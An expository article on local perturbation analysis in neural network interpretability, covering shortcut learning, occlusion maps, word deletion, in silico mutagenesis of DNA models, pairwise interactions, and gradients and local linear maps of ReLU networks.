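# Local perturbation analysis: finding the heuristics a trained neural network has learned

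## Trained networks, heuristics and small changes to an input

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. In an image classifier, the inputs are the colour values of the pixels and the outputs are scores, one for each category. The network computes the outputs through layers of simple arithmetic that use adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them. The output is written f(x; w), where x is the input and w is the weights. A training procedure sets the weights. It starts from random values, compares the network's outputs on example inputs with the right answers, and shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the outputs are accurate enough.

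The trained network f computes a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. No person wrote that rule, and a reader cannot see it in a list of millions of weights. Local perturbation analysis is a group of methods for finding all or part of this rule. An investigator changes one input slightly and observes how the output responds, or differentiates the output with respect to the input to find the response to an infinitesimal change. Researchers have used these methods to detect crude shortcuts, and in some cases to argue that a network had learned a method engineers already knew.

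### Why accuracy leaves the rule open

Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell whether a picture contains a cow. In the training pictures, every cow stands on grass, and the pictures without cows show bare sand. Let a be 1 if a picture contains a cow and 0 otherwise, and let g be 1 if it contains grass and 0 otherwise. A real classifier would have to extract a and g from pixels, but these two numbers are enough to show the difficulty. The table gives the scores that four candidate rules assign to four kinds of picture, where 1 means "cow".

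| Rule | Cow on grass | Sand, no cow | Cow on sand | Grass, no cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow rule: a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass rule: g | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average rule: (a + g)/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Joint rule: a × g | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The training set contains only pictures of cows on grass and pictures of empty sand, and the four rules agree on all of them. A network that follows any one of the rules makes no errors, so training has nothing left to correct. The usual check, testing the network on pictures held back from training, does not help here because the cows in those pictures stand on grass too.

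*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with a real network. The training images showed stars in the top right or bottom left of the frame and moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: sorting by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A standard fully connected network easily sorted new images of the same kind. But it had learned to sort by location, so its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the researchers broke the link between object and location.

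When several rules fit the training data, the one a network learns depends largely on which is easiest to learn. Background colour is easy to learn, and relying on it reduces accuracy only slightly, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out for a classifier of cows and camels. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) models this difference with artificial data in which the values that describe the animal are a hundred times smaller than those that describe the background. A classifier then needs very large weights to use the animal alone, but only ordinary weights to use the background. The network's design also affects which rule it learns. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have used the location shortcut with the stars and moons.

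More varied pictures might change what the network learns, but more pictures of the same kind would not. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine one set of pictures in which 80% of cows stand on green pasture and another, from a different country, in which 90% do. The difference between the sets is a sign that the link between cows and grass is unstable, and their training method uses such differences to discard unstable links. The method depends on the misleading correlation varying between training sets, a condition that *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) calls crucial. The correlation never varies in the all-grass collection, so somebody has to change the background.

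The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through a commercial labelling service. The service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For the two seaside photographs, "cow" was not among the top five labels, although one photograph did get "mammal". Later papers have embellished the example. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) wrongly describes the 2018 work as having trained a network to tell cows from camels. Arjovsky and colleagues correctly present the cow-and-camel network as a thought experiment.

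Beery and colleagues measured the accuracy of a classifier on photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras in the American Southwest. Its error rate was 19.06% at locations that appeared in the training data and 41.04% at new ones. Cropping the pictures to a box around the animal removed most of the scenery and lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. So the scenery is probably not the whole explanation. Lighting, camera type and camera angle also differ between locations, and an investigator cannot tell which of these differences caused the extra errors just by comparing different photographs. To find out, the investigator has to change one thing in a single photograph.

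### Heuristics, perturbations and reliance

A heuristic is a simple rule that gives good answers on familiar inputs and may fail on others. The grass rule, for example, works in a pasture but fails on a beach. An engineered algorithm is a procedure that people designed and wrote down for a task. Examples are the bilateral filter, which smooths an image while keeping its edges sharp, and gradient descent, which lowers an error by repeated small steps. A rule can be both, because engineers also write down heuristics.

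A perturbation is a deliberate change to part of an input, made to see how the network's output responds. For example, an investigator might replace the grass behind a cow with sand and leave every pixel of the cow unchanged. A network relies on a feature if changing that feature alone would change its output. Reliance is therefore different from correlation. Grass goes together with the answer "cow" throughout the training set, whichever rule the network follows. But a network that follows the cow rule still gives a score of 1 when sand replaces the grass, so it does not rely on grass.

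In practice, it is hard to change one feature alone. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be telling apart subtle colours that their eyes should hardly register, but they lost this ability once the researchers controlled for smell. Changing the paint had changed both colour and smell, and the cow pictures have a similar problem. Replacing grass with sand also removes the colour green, so a fall in the score fits a network that detects green as well as one that detects grass.

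The result of even a clean change usually fits more than one rule. Removing the grass lowers the score from 1 to 0 under both the grass rule and the joint rule. The joint rule is therefore a rival rule to the grass rule, meaning a different rule that predicts the same responses to the perturbations tried so far. The investigator can distinguish them by erasing the cow and keeping the grass, which gives a score of 1 under the grass rule and 0 under the joint rule.

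"Local" means concerning the network's behaviour at and near one input, not over all inputs. The same change can have different effects at different inputs. Under the joint rule, removing the grass from a picture of a cow on grass lowers the score from 1 to 0, but adding grass to a picture of empty sand leaves the score at 0. An investigator who tried only the empty sand would wrongly conclude that the network ignores grass.

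### Three questions about a network

Someone who wants to understand the cow classifier may be asking which inputs matter, what rule connects them to the output, or which internal steps carry out the rule. People often confuse these three questions. "Both the animal and the grass matter" is an answer to the first, and it is true of both the average rule and the joint rule. "The score is a × g" is an answer to the second. Neither answer shows whether one group of units inside the network detects cows and another detects grass, with a later layer combining the two, or whether the network computes the score in some other way.

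Neuroscientists have a similar division, which David Marr proposed for studying the brain. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues recommends it for artificial networks and explains it with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits, starting from the least significant and carrying when a sum reaches ten. At the implementation level, it is made of gears or silicon. A customer who enters prices and reads the totals can soon establish that the machine adds, but can't tell from correct totals whether it works in decimal or binary.

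An investigator who perturbs inputs sees only what goes into the network and what comes out. This gives fairly direct evidence about which inputs matter, and enough well-chosen changes narrow down the rule the network follows. The changes give at best hints about the network's internal steps.

### Where the method comes from

Sensitivity analysis is the general practice of changing a system's inputs to see what happens to its outputs. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Karl Pearson's statistics of 1905 and to Ronald Fisher's work on the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s. It became a field of its own in the 1970s and 1980s, when scientists had computer models to examine. Most of these models, like most trained networks, give the same output every time for the same input, so a single comparison can show an effect.

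The word "local" also comes from sensitivity analysis. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (*The future of sensitivity analysis*, 2021) use it for analysis around one "nominal point", and report long-standing criticism of using such analysis to judge how important a factor is in general. Changing factors one at a time also misses effects that appear only when two of them change together. Global methods avoid both problems by varying all the inputs over their whole range, but they take a lot of computation. Miao and Matveev (*Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, 2025) applied a global method to a tiny network for clinical diabetes data and found that they could drop some of its inputs with little loss of accuracy. They could not apply the method to two standard image classifiers, so they used local changes to pixels instead.

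Signal processing contributed the impulse response, which is a filter's output for one brief pulse. For instance, a filter that replaces each sample with the average of itself and its two neighbours turns a pulse of height 1 into three samples of height 1/3. If the filter is linear and treats every position alike, this response determines its output for any signal, because every signal is a sum of shifted and scaled pulses. A neural network as a whole is not linear, so its response to a pulse added to one image holds only for that image and perhaps for others close to it.

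The idea of using small conflicts between cues comes from the study of perception. Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995), in *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination*, borrowed the term "perturbation analysis" from engineering for experiments that shift one depth cue slightly and hold the others fixed. In an earlier experiment of this kind, Landy, Maloney and Young, in *Psychophysical estimation of the human depth combination rule*, held the depth indicated by motion at 6.6 cm and varied the depth indicated by surface texture. Perceived depth changed by about 0.62 cm for each centimetre of change in the depth indicated by texture, for a single observer who was also one of the authors. The changes had to be small because people appear to discount a cue that disagrees strongly with the rest, so an experiment with a large conflict would have measured that discounting instead of how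 people ordinarily combine cues. Users of neural networks face a similar problem whenever an edited image looks like nothing in the training data.

### Cost, access and the contrast with mechanistic interpretability

An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 input numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits, so nobody can test a network on all of them. One of the few alternatives is to study images close to a given one. An investigator who divides an image into 196 square patches and replaces them one at a time needs 197 runs of the network, including one for the original. Replacing every pair of patches as well takes another 19,110 runs, which is still feasible.

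These experiments require only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs, so they can be used on commercial systems whose owners keep the weights private. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) attributes this advantage to black-box methods in general. Computing the exact Jacobian, the table of the rates at which each output changes with each input, normally requires the weights. Many attribution methods, which score each part of an input for its contribution to the output, normally require them too.

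Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's units, layers and the connections between them. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares it to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as the program and the activity of the units as its memory. On this view, reading the weights avoids having to test an impossible number of inputs, because the weights are a finite description, however long, of everything the network does. The work is laborious, and *AutoHebb* (2026) describes the steps for recovering an algorithm from a network that modifies some of its own weights as it runs. They are to retrain ever simpler versions until the smallest adequate one remains, record its hidden activity, replace its components with idealised ones that leave performance intact, and only then analyse the result.

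The two approaches share many techniques. Researchers perturb internal components and take derivatives with respect to them, much as they do with inputs, and *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) classifies the methods for both under the same headings. The approaches differ in what investigators change, and therefore in which of the three questions they can answer.

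Networks trained on the same task can learn different procedures. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Some networks used a procedure known from earlier research, while others used one that nobody had described before. Small changes to the training settings or starting weights could change which procedure a network learned. Testing only whether the answers were correct would not have distinguished these networks.

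Knowing a network's internal steps is not enough to establish its input-output rule either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines a chess-playing network in which earlier researchers had found a look-ahead procedure, which works out the consequences of a move. In some positions the network finds the winning move partway through its layers but then outputs a different one, usually a quiet move instead of a sacrifice. The paper attributes this to a learned preference for safe play that overrides the look-ahead. Someone who changed pieces on the board and recorded only the chosen moves could detect that preference, but could not tell that the network had found the winning move.

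## Replacing and removing parts of an input

The most direct way to probe a network's rule is to run the network on an input, change one part, run it again and subtract. The finite perturbation effect of the change is

f(changed input) − f(original input).

Under the grass rule, replacing the grass behind a cow with sand changes the score from 1 to 0, so the effect is −1. This effect is called "finite" to distinguish it from a derivative. Many papers instead subtract the changed output from the original, so that a part that supports the answer gets a positive score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, defines the effect of covering a patch this way. The investigator also has to choose what to replace the part with, and a poor choice produces an input unlike anything in the training data.

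### Covering patches of an image

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was finding the object in a photograph or just using the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded the classifier's probability for the correct label at each position. This method, called occlusion, produces a map with one value for each position of the square.

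In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The most probable label was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but became "tennis ball" when the square hid the face and left the ball visible. The maps show that the classifier relied on something in the region of the face, but not whether it was the eyes or the fur. In a photograph of a car, the most active group of units in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, but covering a wheel impaired the classification most, so strong activity inside a network is a poor guide to what its output relies on.

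An image with sides of L pixels needs 1 + (L/w)² runs if the patches have sides of w pixels and do not overlap (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026, *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*). Overlapping patches need more runs. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses patches 16 pixels wide and moves them 8 pixels at a time. An image of 224 by 224 pixels then has 27 patch positions in each direction and needs 730 runs. Moving the same patch one pixel at a time would take 43,682 runs.

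### Deleting words

In a sentence, the natural part to remove is a word. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, deleted words from film reviews and measured how much worse the network became at predicting the correct sentiment. Let S be −log of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The importance of a word is then

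(S without the word − S with the word) / S with the word,

averaged over the examples that contain it. (The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, but this version is the one that fits its tables.)

Dividing by S makes the score depend on the network's initial confidence. If deleting a word lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the importance is 5.6, but an equal drop from 0.5 to 0.1 gives only 2.3. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads the sentence in both directions, and only 3.3 in a simpler recurrent network. Li and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's design helps it focus on sentiment words, but some of the gap could also come from the LSTM being more confident.

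Negative scores were more revealing, because they marked words whose removal improved the prediction. One review advised readers to "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", and the network did better without "skip". It also did better without "lacks" in a sentence saying that a film made up for its lack of originality. These errors suggest a heuristic that treats words as positive or negative regardless of context.

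The measured effect of a deletion also depends on whether the investigator records a word's probability or only the model's first choice. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted single words from the text that a language model was continuing. In one case, removing "and" lowered the probability of "complete" as the next word from 14.4% to 8.5%. "Significant" stayed at 12.1% and so became the model's first choice. If "significant" had been at 8%, the same fall of 5.9 points would have left the first choice unchanged. Deleting a word also moves every later word one place earlier, so the change in output may partly reflect the new positions.

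Measuring the effect of deleting each word in a prompt of n words requires n + 1 runs, which takes a lot of computation when n is large. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the prompt if the output responds smoothly when words are partly suppressed, meaning that the higher-order terms of its Taylor expansion shrink quickly. About √(log(1/ε))/ε runs are then enough to estimate the effect of every deletion with an error proportional to ε. These runs also compute derivatives through the network, so someone who can only submit prompts cannot use this method.

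### Every substitution in a DNA sequence

Each position in a DNA sequence holds one of four letters, A, C, G or T, so there are only three alternatives at each position and an investigator can try them all. Biologists call this saturation mutagenesis when they do it in the laboratory. Doing it with a trained network is called in silico mutagenesis.

Kelley, Snoek and Rinn (2016), in *Basset*, trained a network that takes 600 letters of human DNA and predicts whether that stretch is accessible, meaning open to the proteins that bind DNA, in each of 164 cell types. Trying every substitution takes 3 × 600 + 1 = 1,801 runs, and each run gives predictions for all the cell types. For each position and cell type, they then calculated two scores:

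- loss = f(original) − the lowest f among the three substitutions
- gain = the highest f among the three substitutions − f(original)

Suppose the original sequence has a predicted accessibility of 0.60, and the three substitutions at one position give 0.20, 0.55 and 0.70. The loss is 0.40 and the gain is 0.10.

A high loss score marks a letter that the current prediction depends on. In one sequence accessible in embryonic stem cells, the high loss scores fell on and around the motif TGASTCA (S is C or G), where a group of proteins called AP-1 binds. Laboratory data confirmed that they bind there. Across the genome, loss scores correlated at only 0.188 with a measure of how well evolution has preserved each letter, and adding the gain scores raised the correlation to 0.221.

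A high gain marks a position where a substitution would create something new, such as a protein binding site. An investigator who looked only for letters that the prediction already depends on would miss such positions. At a position linked to the skin condition vitiligo, for example, the common letter is T. Changing it to C raised the predicted probability of accessibility in embryonic stem cells from 0.8% to 73.24%, because it created a binding site for the protein CTCF. In laboratory data, 11 cell types showed significant CTCF binding at this position, and all 11 carried the C.

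The effect of a motif also depends on the letters next to it. When Kelley and colleagues inserted the AP-1 motif into random sequences, the average prediction for one type of breast cell was 0.49 with favourable letters on both sides. Putting a T before the motif lowered the average to 0.25, and putting a T before it and an A after it lowered the average to 0.10.

### Changing two parts at once

To measure the effects that single changes miss, an investigator makes each change alone and then both at once. The interaction is

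f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither),

where "both" means the input with both changes, and "neither" means the original. It equals the joint effect minus the sum of the two separate effects.

Suppose a scorer returns 1 if two adjacent letters are GC and 0 otherwise. Starting from GC, changing G to A gives AC, and changing C to T gives GT. Both score 0, so each single mutation lowers the score by 1, and adding the two effects predicts a drop of 2. But making both mutations gives AT, which lowers the score by only 1 because the first mutation already reduced it to 0. The interaction is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. The table compares this scorer with two others.

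| Scorer | GC | AC | GT | AT | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only for GC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 for the G plus 0.5 for the C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if either letter is right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With the last scorer, neither mutation alone has any effect, because one correct letter is enough. The same problem arises when a language model is given several sources. *Cited but Unused* (2026) points out that deleting one passage changes little when the others repeat its content.

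The starting input matters here, as it did with the joint rule for cows and grass. No single substitution in AT changes the GC scorer's output, but the double mutation to GC raises it to 1. The interaction is again 1.

The interaction between two features also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose each feature adds 2 to the log-odds of an answer, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so the log-odds are 4 with both features present, 2 with one and 0 with neither. The interaction on this scale is zero. Converted to probabilities, the same outputs are 0.982, 0.881 and 0.5, and the interaction is −0.28. It is negative only because one feature already brings the probability close to 1, which leaves little room for the second to raise it.

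Testing every pair of positions in Basset's 600-position input would take more than 1.6 million runs, because there are 179,700 pairs and each has nine double substitutions. Larger groups would require even more runs. *SPEX* (2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where "never" reverses the meaning of "fails". There are 64 ways to keep or mask the six words in this sentence, and the number doubles with every extra word. The SPEX method assumes that most interactions are close to zero and searches for the few that are not. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), this allows it to handle about 1,000 words or other input features.

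### Dependency maps in genomic language models

Studying pairs of positions takes less computation when a network predicts every position of its input. Genomic language models, for example, are trained to predict each letter of a DNA or RNA sequence from the letters around it. *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements* (Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues, *Nature Genetics*, 2025) applied such a method to 14 of these models.

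They changed the letter at one position, the query, to each of its three alternatives. After each change they read the model's probabilities for the four letters at another position, the target, and converted them to odds. If a letter's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, its odds fall from 4 to 0.25. The new odds are 1/16 of the old, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is −4. The dependency of the target on the query is the largest such logarithm, ignoring signs, among the twelve combinations of substitution and target letter. Repeating this for every query and target gives a square map of dependencies.

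The method uses no double mutants. For a model that reads in both directions, a 600-letter sequence needs the same 1,801 runs as before, because each run gives predictions for all the targets. The odds still contain information about pairs of positions. If each position could hold only two letters, and the model's outputs were exact conditional probabilities, the log of the odds ratio would equal the interaction formula applied to the log-probability of the whole sequence. The categorical Jacobian is a similar table for protein language models.

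Averaging a substitution's effects over all targets gives a single score. In nine human promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, these scores tracked the measured effects of 8,635 mutations better than standard measures of evolutionary conservation did. Unlike the single scores, the full maps also showed which letters work together. A transfer RNA is a strand that folds back on itself so that distant letters pair up, and these pairs appeared in the maps as diagonal stripes. For 172 yeast transfer RNAs, the dependencies identified the pairs almost perfectly. In a transfer RNA from another microbe, they also identified six of the eight contacts that exist only in the three-dimensional fold. Each of those six had a dependency above 6, meaning the odds changed by a factor of more than 64.

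The maps also detected pseudoknots, in which a loop pairs with a strand outside it. In 92% of comparisons across 2,530 structures, a randomly chosen pseudoknot pair had a higher dependency than a randomly chosen pair that was not in contact. In the bacterium *E. coli*, the maps indicated four previously unreported RNA structures, which chemical experiments supported. Programs designed to predict ordinary RNA pairing still did better than the maps at that task.

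Some patterns in the maps came from the design of the models. The Nucleotide Transformer models predict letters in groups of six, and their maps contain six-by-six blocks along the diagonal that have no biological meaning. A reader unaware of the grouping could easily mistake these blocks for binding sites, which also appear as blocks.

### Patch size and step size

The size of the changed part can also create or hide effects. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, placed a tennis ball on a black image of 224 by 224 pixels and made occlusion maps with patches of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, the three smallest patches gave blank maps, because enough of the ball stayed visible for the classifier to recognise it. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was much larger than the ball, because a larger patch touches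 the ball at more positions. Moved one pixel at a time along a row, a 5-pixel patch touches the ball at 23 positions and a 53-pixel patch at 71.

Averaging overlapping patches also spreads an effect to nearby pixels. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) gives each pixel the average effect of all the patches that cover it. Suppose a network uses only pixel 10 in a row, and covering that pixel lowers the output by 1. With patches five pixels wide and a step of one, pixel 10 scores 1. The four pixels on each side also get positive scores, from 0.8 at pixels 9 and 11 down to 0.2 at pixels 6 and 14, even though the network ignores them.

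Moving the patch in large steps can miss an effect completely. Suppose an object occupies pixels 6 to 15, and the output falls only if a patch covers at least eight of them. Ten-pixel patches with a step of ten cover pixels 1 to 10 and then 11 to 20. Each covers five pixels of the object, so the output does not change. A step of five adds a patch over pixels 6 to 15, which covers the whole object, so the output falls. Small changes in step size may matter less in practice. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) found almost no difference between steps of one and five pixels with its own variant of the method.

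Sometimes the signal has a natural unit to cover. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) studies faults in mains electricity and covers exactly one cycle of the current, 64 samples, at a time. A shorter gap would leave part of a cycle, which the network might respond to. Brain recordings have no such obvious unit. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses windows of 50 samples as a compromise, since larger ones blur the location of an effect and smaller ones may not disturb a widely spread signal enough. For photographs, *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels and preferred 35 because the maps looked both sharp and smooth. How the maps look gives no reason to think that the network uses features of that size.

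Someone who does not know the right patch size can start with large patches and divide only those whose removal has an effect. Jessica Rumbelow, an AI researcher who uses this approach on prompts, notes that it saves the most runs when only a few words matter and can take more runs than deleting words one by one when most of them do. Danese and colleagues tested their own version on artificial images of up to 8,192 pixels a side, each with one small target. At the largest size it needed about 200 runs, whereas covering every 8-pixel patch would have taken more than a million. The highest-scoring pixel fell on the target in at least 99.5% of the images. With about the same number of runs, ordinary occlusion found the target in fewer than 1% of the largest images, because its patches had to be hundreds of pixels wide. However, the search can miss evidence that a second region duplicates, because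 it never divides a large patch whose removal changes little.

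## The derivative and the network's local linear map

A derivative measures the effect of changing one input number by a vanishingly small amount, so there is no patch size to choose. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the derivatives of a single output with respect to all 150,528 numbers in an image. Changing each number separately would take 150,529 runs, including one on the original image. However, derivatives describe only very small changes, so their predictions for larger ones can be badly wrong.

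### The gradient and the Jacobian

The sensitivity of an output f to an input x1 is the partial derivative ∂f/∂x1, the rate at which f changes when x1 changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. The gradient is the list of one output's sensitivities to each input. If f = x1² + 3x2, the gradient is (2x1, 3), which equals (4, 3) when x1 = 2. Raising x1 from 2 to 2.01 therefore raises f by about 0.04.

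A network with several outputs has a gradient for each. Stacking these gradients as rows gives the Jacobian J, and multiplying J by a small change in the input gives the approximate change in every output.

### One matrix for each region

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias. If the result z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. In symbols, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A small network with two such units is

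f = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − 1).

The two units divide the plane of possible inputs into four regions, and f has a different linear formula in each.

| Region | Units on | f | Gradient | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 < x1 and x2 < 1 | first | x1 − x2 | (1, −1) | 0 |
| x2 < x1 and x2 > 1 | both | x1 − 1 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| x2 > x1 and x2 > 1 | second | x2 − 1 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| x2 > x1 and x2 < 1 | neither | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

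At the input (2, 0.5), f is 1.5 and the gradient is (1, −1). At (2, 1.5), f is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0). Moving x2 from 0.5 to 1.5 therefore changes f by −0.5, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a change of −1. The prediction is correct until x2 = 1, where the second unit switches on and its output starts to increase as fast as the first unit's decreases.

The sensitivity to x2 is zero at (2, 1.5), but the network still uses x2. Both units depend on it, with opposite effects, and at (2, 3) raising x2 raises f.

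Every ReLU network behaves this way. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network computes f(x) = A x + b for some matrix A and offset b, which together make up its local linear map. With one hidden layer, the formulas are

A = W2 D W1 and b = W2 D b1 + b2,

where W1 and W2 are the weights of the two layers, b1 and b2 are their biases, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. At (2, 0.5), D removes the second unit's row from W1 and leaves (1, −1). Each further layer adds another W and another D to the product. Differentiating A x + b gives A, so A is the Jacobian throughout the region, as Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out.

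*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formulas and a procedure for listing all the regions in a bounded set of inputs. The procedure starts from one input, uses linear programming to find the flat walls of the region around it, crosses each wall into the neighbouring region, and repeats this for each layer.

### Rows, columns and singular vectors

The rows and columns of A answer different questions. Suppose the two-unit network has a second output, g = ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − 1). At (2, 1.5) its local linear map is:

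| Output | x1 | x2 | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| g | 1 | −2 | 1 |

A row shows how the inputs contribute to one output. The second row gives g = 1 × 2 − 2 × 1.5 + 1 = 0. A column shows how one input affects every output. The column for x2 is (0, −2), so a small rise in x2 leaves f unchanged and lowers g by twice as much. In a network that turns one image into another, a row gives the weight of each input pixel in one output pixel, and a column shows how one input pixel affects the whole output image. Both can be viewed as images.

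The full matrix is usually too large to be practical. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels it has about four billion entries and takes up 16 gigabytes, according to Gaa, Weickert and colleagues (2025), in *The Filter Echo*. But an investigator can compute any row or column without storing the rest:

- For a column, put a 1 at the chosen input and 0 everywhere else, and multiply by each layer's W and D in order.
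- For a row, put a 1 at the chosen output and 0 everywhere else, and multiply by the transposed matrices in reverse order. This is backpropagation, the procedure that also computes derivatives during training.

The column calculation can run alongside the network's ordinary computation, since it needs each D only when it reaches that layer. The row calculation begins at the last layer, so it can't start until the network has finished, and it must keep every D in memory.

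Rows and columns each concern a single pixel. The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds patterns across many pixels that the map treats as a unit. It writes the linear part of the map as

A x = s1 (v1 · x) u1 + s2 (v2 · x) u2 + …

Each term measures how much of an input pattern v the input contains, multiplies that amount by a singular value s, and adds that multiple of a pattern u to the output. For example, suppose A replaces two pixels with their average, so that (10, 6) becomes (8, 8). The SVD shows that A keeps the pixels' common brightness, with a singular value of 1, and discards their difference, with a singular value of 0. Raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount therefore has no effect on the output. This is hard to see from the entries of A, which are all 0.5 and suggest that both pixels always matter.

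The pattern v with the largest singular value is the direction in which a small change to the input has the largest effect on the output. Dropping the terms with small singular values reduced the storage for Gaa and colleagues' filters by a factor of 20 to 100.

### The neural echo

Wang, Gaa and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Echo*, extend the impulse response from linear filters to neural networks, building on earlier work that had extended it to hand-designed nonlinear filters. They write the output as

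u = S x,

where the state transition matrix S depends on the input x. A column of S is a source echo, which shows how the value at one input location spreads through the output. A row is a drain echo, which shows which input values contributed to one output.

Their main example is a denoising network that predicts the noise in an image and subtracts it. Without biases, the algorithm for a source echo is:

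1. Start with the image and with an impulse, which is 1 at the chosen pixel and 0 elsewhere.
2. At each layer, multiply both by the layer's weights.
3. At each ReLU, note which values computed from the image are positive. Keep the values at those positions in both signals, and set the others to 0.
4. After the last layer, subtract each result from what it started as. The image gives the denoised image, and the impulse gives the source echo.

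Step 3 matters most because the image alone determines which units are on. In the two-unit network, an impulse at x2 becomes (−1, 1) after the first layer's weights. An ordinary ReLU would turn this into (0, 1), giving an output of 1. But at (2, 0.5) only the first unit is on, so the algorithm keeps (−1, 0) and outputs −1, the correct sensitivity. Feeding the network an image with one bright pixel would therefore not produce a source echo.

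Biases are a difficulty because no matrix multiplication can add a constant. Wang and colleagues borrow a solution from computer graphics and geometry, homogeneous coordinates, which append a 1 to the input. At (2, 1.5) the first layer of the two-unit network then becomes

| | x1 | x2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Second unit | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Appended 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both units are on, so adding the first two rows gives (1, 0, −1), which is the gradient (1, 0) followed by the offset −1. In a deep network, the last column is the sum of all the biases after the later layers have acted on each one. Wang and colleagues call this column the bias echo and compute it separately. Mohan and colleagues avoided the offset by training networks without biases.

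### Saliency maps

A classifier's score for one category is a single output, so its gradient is a single row of the Jacobian, which Wang and colleagues call a drain echo. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) displays this row as an image and calls it a saliency map. A colour pixel has three sensitivities, and the map shows the largest absolute value among them. If the sensitivities to red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, the map shows 0.5 for that pixel.

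To test whether the bright areas of the map fell on the object, Simonyan and colleagues entered a competition for locating objects in photographs. They took the most salient pixels as examples of the object's colours and the least salient as examples of the background's, and a standard segmentation program used these to separate the object from the background. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained only on category labels, not locations. The maps evidently contain information about where the object is, though the segmentation program also contributed to the result.

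A map that ignores signs cannot show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that dropping the signs nevertheless gave clearer maps for photographs. They point out that a classifier that recognises balls by their contrast with the background might have positive sensitivities on a white ball and negative ones on a black ball. For handwritten digits, which are always white, the sign is useful because a positive value marks evidence for the category.

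### When the state transition matrix is not the Jacobian

In a ReLU network, S is the Jacobian everywhere except on the boundaries between regions. Inside a region, a small enough change to the input leaves every unit on or off as before, so holding the pattern fixed gives the same result as differentiating through it. On a boundary the Jacobian may not exist, but S is still defined because the algorithm counts a unit with a sum of 0 as off.

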